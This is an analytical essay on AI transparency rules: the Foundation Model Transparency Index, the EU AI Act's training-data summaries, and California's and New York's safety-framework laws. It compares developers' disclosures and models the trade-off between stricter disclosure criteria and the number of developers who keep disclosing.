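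The help desk with Spanish-speaking customers learns little from these documents. Anthropic lists Spanish among its training languages, OpenAI mentions "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages, and Google describes its mix as representative of the internet. The template requires a description of the languages but no percentages. IBM's 2025 Index report is more informative than any of these documents because it gives Spanish's share of the training text, 2.1%.

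Yet the two highest scorers in the 2025 Index, IBM and Writer, are both on the lab's list of missing summaries, IBM for its newer Granite models and Writer for two of its models. The list is preliminary, and the lab admits that summaries are hard to find, so the companies may have published theirs somewhere obscure. They may also believe that they don't need one. Still, a high score in a voluntary index evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will promptly complete a compulsory form.

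### Documents the public doesn't see

The AI Act requires other documents besides the public summary. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that providers must also document certain information for authorities or "downstream providers", companies that build the model into their own systems. The AI Office can demand technical documentation and test a model itself.

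Regulators and customers may therefore know more than a vague public summary reveals. If the help desk's owner builds a model into its own system, it may be entitled to information that the developer doesn't publish. The novelist isn't a regulator or a downstream provider, so she gets only the public summary. The AI Office won't look into her case either. According to the Commission's notice, the office will check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but not whether the provider used a particular work.

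### Safety frameworks in California and New York

California's second disclosure law, SB 53, covers catastrophic risks rather than training data and has also applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a safety framework describing how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights.

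A developer could describe its "approach" to each subject in general terms and reasonably claim to have complied. xAI's safety framework (2025), published the day before SB 53 took effect, says "we conduct careful measurement of concerning model propensities" and gives deception and sycophancy as examples. An honest company and a careless one could both write that sentence, so a reader would also need to know the test, the result and the level at which xAI would act.

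SB 53 also makes a developer liable for a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't follow its own framework. This gives developers some reason to keep their promises, but it makes specific promises riskier than vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to delay any release if its model helps more than 10% of novices through a dangerous laboratory task, and another promises to "weigh the results carefully". If both release a model that helps 15%, only the first has clearly broken its promise, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording.

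The law is more exact about the report that must accompany each new model, which has to include the release date, supported languages, kinds of output and intended uses. A help desk, for example, can at least find out whether a developer officially supports Spanish. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and disclose how far outsiders were involved, but "summarise" leaves them about as much room to be vague as "high-level" does.

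New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires similar frameworks from similar companies. Both states also require developers to report serious safety incidents to the authorities, within 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California. Developers can't easily meet a deadline with a vague statement, because it is clear whether a report arrived on time. But these reports go to officials, so they don't help a reader who is choosing a model.

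### One company under two laws

OpenAI has answered both the Californian law and the European one, which allows a comparison of the wording with the company held constant.

| Subject | OpenAI's statement for California | OpenAI's summary for the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All its public systems | GPT-6 Astra and later releases based on it |
| Public datasets | "Publicly available data" | Common Crawl, and a description of others |
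| Amount of data | "Trillions of tokens" of all kinds | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, over 1 billion images, and over 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Synthetic data | Used | Used, with three of the models that made it named |
| Start of data collection | About 2018 | About March 2013, for crawled data |
| Websites crawled | Not mentioned | Kinds of site |

OpenAI gave the EU more detail on every line. The template probably explains much of this, because a blank box labelled "crawler name" is hard to fill with anything but a name, whereas a company writing its own paragraphs can leave the subject out. But the EU also threatens large fines and section 3111 doesn't, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the form and how much to the penalty.

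Requiring the same fact in a fixed place also helps readers notice dates that need explaining. OpenAI didn't exist until 2015, so its own crawler can't have been collecting pages in 2013. The 2013 date may refer to pages that someone else had archived, or to when the pages first appeared. Readers can notice the discrepancy only because OpenAI had to give a month and a year.

Comparing fields within the European summary gives better evidence about penalties, because the same fine applies to every field. OpenAI gave up little by naming its crawler, which website owners can already see in their own records, and three of its own models. The threat of a fine was enough to make OpenAI fill in the domain field, but the company didn't name any domains, although the instructions for that field are among the most exact in the template. A list of domains would show competitors where to look for data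 and rightsholders whom to sue.

Summaries may become more specific if the AI Office requires a developer to correct a vague one. The office has the power to do so, and its notice commits providers to report "in good faith". If it accepts ".com, .org, and .net" as a list of domain names, other developers will have no reason to publish an actual list, just as California's developers had no reason to name their datasets after OpenAI and Anthropic left theirs unnamed.

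## What is lost when disclosure criteria become stricter?

A stricter pass rule gets more information from every developer that still answers, but some developers may stop answering. The following model uses invented numbers to illustrate when the stricter rule is worthwhile.

Suppose every developer values a point at 1. Let *t* be the specificity that the pass rule requires, from 0 (a statement that fits every model) to 1 (everything a reader could use). The burden of disclosing at that level is *k* × *t*, where *k* varies evenly across developers from 0 to 2. A developer discloses if *k* × *t* is at most 1. Silence counts as 0, so the average information per developer is *t* multiplied by the share of developers that disclose.

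| Required specificity | Share disclosing | Average information | Average if every developer has *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 0.5 | 0 |

Raising the requirement from 0.2 to 0.5 doesn't stop any developer from disclosing, because even a developer with *k* = 2 has a cost of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and breaks even. At 0.8, every developer with *k* above 1.25 stops disclosing. Readers get 0.3 more from 62.5% of developers and 0.5 less from the other 37.5%, which cancels out. In the last column, every developer would face a cost of 1.2 for a point worth 1, so they all stop disclosing at once.

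The average weights all developers equally, but readers may care most about those that stop disclosing. If those developers serve half of all users, the average information per user falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Something similar may be happening with computing power. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

Half credit, as in STREAM, gets silent developers to disclose something but lets others stop at the minimum. Suppose a developer can earn half a point at a specificity of 0.25 and the full point at 0.8. Every developer now discloses something, since even at *k* = 2 the burden of earning the half point is only 0.5. Earning the second half point adds a burden of *k* × 0.55, so only developers with *k* below about 0.91 do so. The share earning the full point falls from 62.5% to 45%, and average specificity stays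 at 0.5. Half credit helps more when every developer has *k* = 1.5, raising the average from 0 to 0.25.

A legal penalty changes the result more. If the regulator fines silence at 0.6, even the developer with *k* = 2 discloses at 0.8, and the average rises to 0.8. This works only if the regulator treats a vague answer as silence. The fine is a clear improvement only if the burden of disclosure falls on developers alone. If part of *k* is a security risk to the public, the fine exposes the public to that risk.

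### Participation

The share of contacted companies that agreed to report to the Index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The stricter criteria may not explain the whole drop, because the team also contacted a different set of companies. Wan and colleagues name 22 of the 23 companies they contacted in 2025. Eleven of those had taken part in 2024, and seven of the eleven (64%) agreed to report again. None of the 11 newly named companies agreed to report.

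The four companies that dropped out were Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI. Anthropic still discussed its scores with the team at length, so a company can decline to write a report and still engage. Wan and colleagues don't list stricter criteria among the reasons for declining, although the company that was too busy might have completed an easier form.

Stricter criteria could still reduce participation, because each company must decide whether to complete the whole form. Suppose a company takes part only if it expects to earn at least 40 points. If it expected 50 but new rules disqualified 15 of its answers, it would decline, and readers would also lose the 35 answers that would still have passed. The Index team limited this loss by writing reports for six of the companies, but it could use only public information.

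### Trade secrets and security

Google gave the most detailed defence of withholding information. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, it declined to disclose how much computing it used to train Gemini 2.5. It argued that competitors could combine the figure with the model's size, architecture and training data to work out Google's methods.

The arithmetic supports Google. Engineers often estimate the operations used in training, *C*, with the rule of thumb

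*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *T*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *T* is the number of training tokens. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* contains a worked example: 6 × 50 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can calculate the third.

But this argument doesn't justify withholding all three figures. A total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations fits both a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 20 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. Google could therefore have published one of the figures without revealing the other two, but it published none of them.

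IBM and Writer published their models' parameter counts, training tokens and compute. Stanford CRFM records 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens for IBM's model, which imply 5.76 × 10²³ operations. That is within 2% of the total IBM calculated from its chip-hours. So a developer can publish all three figures, and outsiders can check them against each other. But IBM had less to lose than Google. It gives away its model's weights, so anyone can count the parameters, and a competitor has little reason to copy the training of a fairly small model.

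Google also withheld the names of its public datasets, writing that such details could help attackers with data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to change a model's behaviour. That worry is reasonable for a small dataset that anyone can edit. Google gave no reason for withholding the share of text in each language, and data poisoning would be a weak one, because those figures give an attacker little idea where to plant material.

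Security is often a reason to leave out details, but not to say nothing. Eight developers described how they protect their model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security when they decline to answer other questions. Wan and colleagues believe that developers can give the detail this indicator requires with little or no loss of security.

Google objects to reporting energy use on the grounds that there is no standard method, and the answers from IBM and Writer support this. IBM assumed that each chip draws 0.91 kilowatts, including the data centre's overheads, while Writer assumed about 0.4. Writer reported 140 megawatt-hours for 340,000 chip-hours, but IBM's assumption would have given about 309 megawatt-hours. A reader who compared only the totals could mistake this difference in method for a difference in efficiency. A careful reader can correct for it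 because both companies explained their methods, and Google could have published an estimate with the same kind of explanation.

### Liability for admitted risks

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities partly because they fear lawsuits. But legal caution can also favour disclosure. All 13 developers published their terms of use, which set out how liability is divided between developers, deployers and users and can help a developer defend itself in court. A developer's lawyers therefore resist a stricter rule on test results but might not resist one on terms of use.

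Under a transparency index, a developer that never ran a risk test scores zero, the same as one that ran the test and hid the result. A law can require developers to run the test and disclose the result.

Lawmakers could also limit how people use the results in court. In the United States, people suing for damages after an air crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence. A similar rule for AI risk tests would give developers less reason to stay silent, but people harmed by a model would find it harder to win compensation.

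### Small and open projects

The 2023 critics of the Index expected a long scorecard to favour established companies, which already employ people to write documents. In their post for EleutherAI, they count more than ten questions that make no sense for a research model that anyone can download under a permissive licence. The makers of such a model can't know how many people it affects or which industries use it without monitoring their users, which the critics consider a breach of trust.

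The Index team told the critics that a developer could earn points on user data by stating that it didn't store or sell any. The critics replied that it was unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might criticise them for. The 2025 rules partly meet this objection by giving credit to developers that explain which information they lack and who has it. The Index also now scores only companies, so academic and non-profit projects don't risk a low score.

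Long disclosure forms burden small developers most. A form that takes 400 hours to fill in would use about 4% of a five-person start-up's annual working time, but almost none of a 5,000-person company's. Most of this burden comes from the number of questions, not how strict they are. Strictness matters more to companies with secrets, because an open project can often copy the exact figure from its own public files.

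The available results fit this distinction. Writer and AI21 Labs, both start-ups, came second and third in the 2025 Index, and smaller companies and public projects wrote the best training data summaries under the EU's rules. But small developers that found the forms too burdensome may be missing from these results, so the burden could be greater than it seems.

### Broken comparisons between years

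*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, so readers could compare a company's answers to each one. Only nine of those indicators stayed the same in 2025, which leaves readers very little evidence of whether a company has become more open.

Graders could also have scored the 2025 answers under the old versions of the 36 reworked indicators. This would have preserved more of the comparison, but each grader would have had to make roughly 13 × 36 = 468 decisions on top of 1,300. Even then, companies had written their answers for the new rules, so they might have left out details that the old ones rewarded.

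Some of the lost comparisons weren't worth much, such as whether a company could still earn the capabilities point with "more useful responses".

### Answers written to fit the rule

A more exact rule also makes it clearer what a developer can leave out. For example, the 2025 rule on risk tests requires clear results for most of the risks a developer lists. Google listed ten: six kinds of harmful content and four severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The graders found results for the four severe risks but no precise figures for most of the ten, and gave Google a zero. If Google had listed only the four severe ones, the same results would have covered its whole list and probably earned the point. Another rule requires the list to be complete, but graders can't see which risks a developer considered and didn't mention.

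Companies also get no credit for useful facts that no indicator covers. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI discloses much more than Anthropic about its models' effects on users' mental health. The Index has no indicator for this, so a company that cared only about its score would spend the time on something else. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in 1991. When an employer pays for the tasks it can measure, workers have a reason to neglect the others. Stricter rules can make this worse, because each point takes more staff time.

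Requiring developers to disclose numbers can also produce inconsistent ones. Writer's figures of 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and 340,000 chip-hours imply about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour. That is more than five times the rate IBM measured on Nvidia's H100 chips, and close to the H100's theoretical maximum at the numerical precision developers commonly use in training. Writer may have trained at a lower precision, which is faster, or one of its estimates may be wrong. One entry in its report describes a mixture of A100 and H100 chips, while the next mentions only H100s.

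Writer's public statements about its data are also hard to reconcile. In an interview with SiliconANGLE (2025), a product director said Writer had trained the model entirely on synthetic data, yet the company's answer on data size includes 15 million scanned documents. All these entries earned their points. But a vaguer rule wouldn't have made Writer's figures more accurate, and it would have made the problem harder for outsiders to notice.

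### Too much to read

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that laws requiring disclosure seldom help people make better decisions. They distinguish overload, when a single document is too long or complex to absorb, from accumulation, when people receive so many disclosures that they can't deal with them all, even if each one is manageable. They also argue that lawmakers find it easy to add requirements and seldom remove them.

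The Index is open to this criticism. A company comparing eight models would have to read 800 entries, which would take more than 13 hours at a minute each. Wan and colleagues also found that answers have become longer, partly because the team now asks for them to be self-contained.

But Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mainly concerned with ordinary people facing unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a loan or agreeing to medical treatment. Few consumers will read a transparency report. Its likely readers are researchers, journalists and corporate buyers, who can search for the two or three entries they need and pass on what they find.

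Strict rules don't have to make answers longer. Google's answer about carbon emissions runs to more than 200 words and doesn't give a figure for the emissions from training Gemini 2.5. IBM gave its estimate, 295.2 tonnes, and the calculation behind it in one sentence. Strict grading can also save readers time, because they can see from a zero that Google's answer lacks the figure without having to read it. Asking fewer questions is a more effective way to reduce overload than relaxing the rules.

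Software can do some of the reading too. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes how IBM released facts about its Granite 4.0 models and their datasets in a machine-readable format. Customers can use the files to compare models or check them against company policies, and developers can generate model cards from the files automatically. This would help a buyer most if every developer used the same fields and filled them with facts, because software can't extract a carbon figure from a 200-word statement that doesn't include one.

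### Is silence worse than a vague statement?

A buyer who looks only at scores is usually better off when a developer says nothing than when it makes an empty statement, because saying nothing scores zero, while the empty statement may pass. Saying nothing may also be safer for naive readers, because vague, flattering claims can mislead them.

Researchers can lose useful information when a developer stops giving partial answers. Google failed the indicator on computing hardware because it didn't give the number of chips. But it disclosed that it trained the model on "multiple" groups of 8,960 chips, which means at least 17,920. A researcher could use that minimum in an estimate, but wouldn't have it if Google had written "Not disclosed". A strict rule gives an incomplete answer like Google's the same zero as a vague one.

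A regulator or a customer with a complaint may also prefer a weak statement to none. If a developer writes that it removes personal information from its training data, someone who finds that it doesn't can accuse it of misleading the public. That accusation is harder to make if the developer has said nothing. But the statement has to be specific enough to be false, and a statement like "we take privacy seriously" rarely is.

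A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book loses nothing if a stricter rule leads the developer to stay silent about its training data rather than call it "a diverse mix of public data." She gains if the rule persuades even one developer to name its datasets.

### Ranges instead of exact figures

The Index already accepts figures rounded to one significant digit. If a developer reports 1 × 10²⁴ operations and 4 trillion tokens, the true values could be anywhere from 0.95 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations and from 3.5 to 4.5 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb then puts the number of parameters used for each token between 35 and 71 billion. A competitor would learn only roughly how large the model is.

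Google declined to answer even at that level of precision, so rounding won't persuade every company to disclose. Wider ranges might, but some, like the EU's top band for text, are too wide to distinguish developers. It makes more sense to base the range on the decision a reader has to make. For example, a regulator deciding whether a model is large enough to fall under California's safety law needs to know only whether its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

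### Delayed publication

Technical secrets about a model become less valuable as newer models replace it. A developer could therefore publish how much computing power and data it used for training a year after release, when competitors would gain less from knowing. Researchers could still use the figures to study long-term trends, but the figures would come too late for buyers choosing among new models.

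Delaying safety results is a problem because people are exposed to a model's risks as soon as they can use it. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reports that Google released the model card late and promised a fuller technical report when the final version became available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the information in the six-page card "meager".

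A letter described in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) asked Google to publish safety evaluations for all future models on a set timeline and to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. Both are sensible conditions for letting a developer delay its report. Without a deadline and a clear starting point, the developer can keep postponing the report by calling a model unfinished when the public already uses it.

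### Disclosure to auditors or regulators only

A developer can let an auditor see information that would be risky to publish. IBM earned the Index's point for outside access to its training data by naming the audit firm Schellman. Schellman had access while auditing IBM for certification under ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Another developer, Writer, gives no outsiders access to its data, citing confidentiality, security and the proprietary nature of its models.

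A confidential audit protects trade secrets, but the public learns only that someone had access to the data. A novelist can't learn from a certificate of good management whether her book was included, nor can a help desk learn how much of the text was Spanish. The audit would be more useful if the auditor published specific findings, such as "We measured the files, and these are the five largest sources." Readers would then know the largest sources and have reason to believe the list, without seeing the data.

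Regulators can require developers to disclose more information than auditors hired by the developer can, but the public may not benefit directly. Wan and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires little public disclosure from foundation model developers. The accompanying Code of Practice only encourages companies to consider publishing the documents they prepare for the authorities.

### Exemptions by size

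The EU and California already require less from smaller companies. Revenue thresholds are easy to check, but they can exempt a small company whose model millions of people use. Letting developers decide which of their models the requirements cover is riskier. Fortune reports that OpenAI announced in 2025 that it wouldn't publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI argued that its reasoning models did better on many benchmarks, but a customer using GPT-4.1 would still want to know the model's risks.

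Exempting developers from particular questions would fit the 2023 critics' complaint better than exempting whole companies. An open project could skip questions about users it can't count but still have to name its datasets, which takes little effort. The form would need to mark the skipped questions as not applicable and leave them out of the total so that the project didn't lose points.

### A fixed core of indicators

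An index could keep some indicators unchanged for several editions and revise the others freely. Keeping more indicators unchanged makes comparisons between editions more reliable. With only nine unchanged indicators, a company that loses one point drops by 11 percentage points on that part of the scorecard, compared with 4 percentage points if there are 25.

Keeping a core set of indicators unchanged would give companies years to learn the easiest way to pass them. Indicators can also become uninformative once every developer passes, as with those on terms of use. Indicators that require a figure suit the core better than those that accept a description. For example, companies have known the rule for data size since 2023, but they still have to publish the figure to earn the point.
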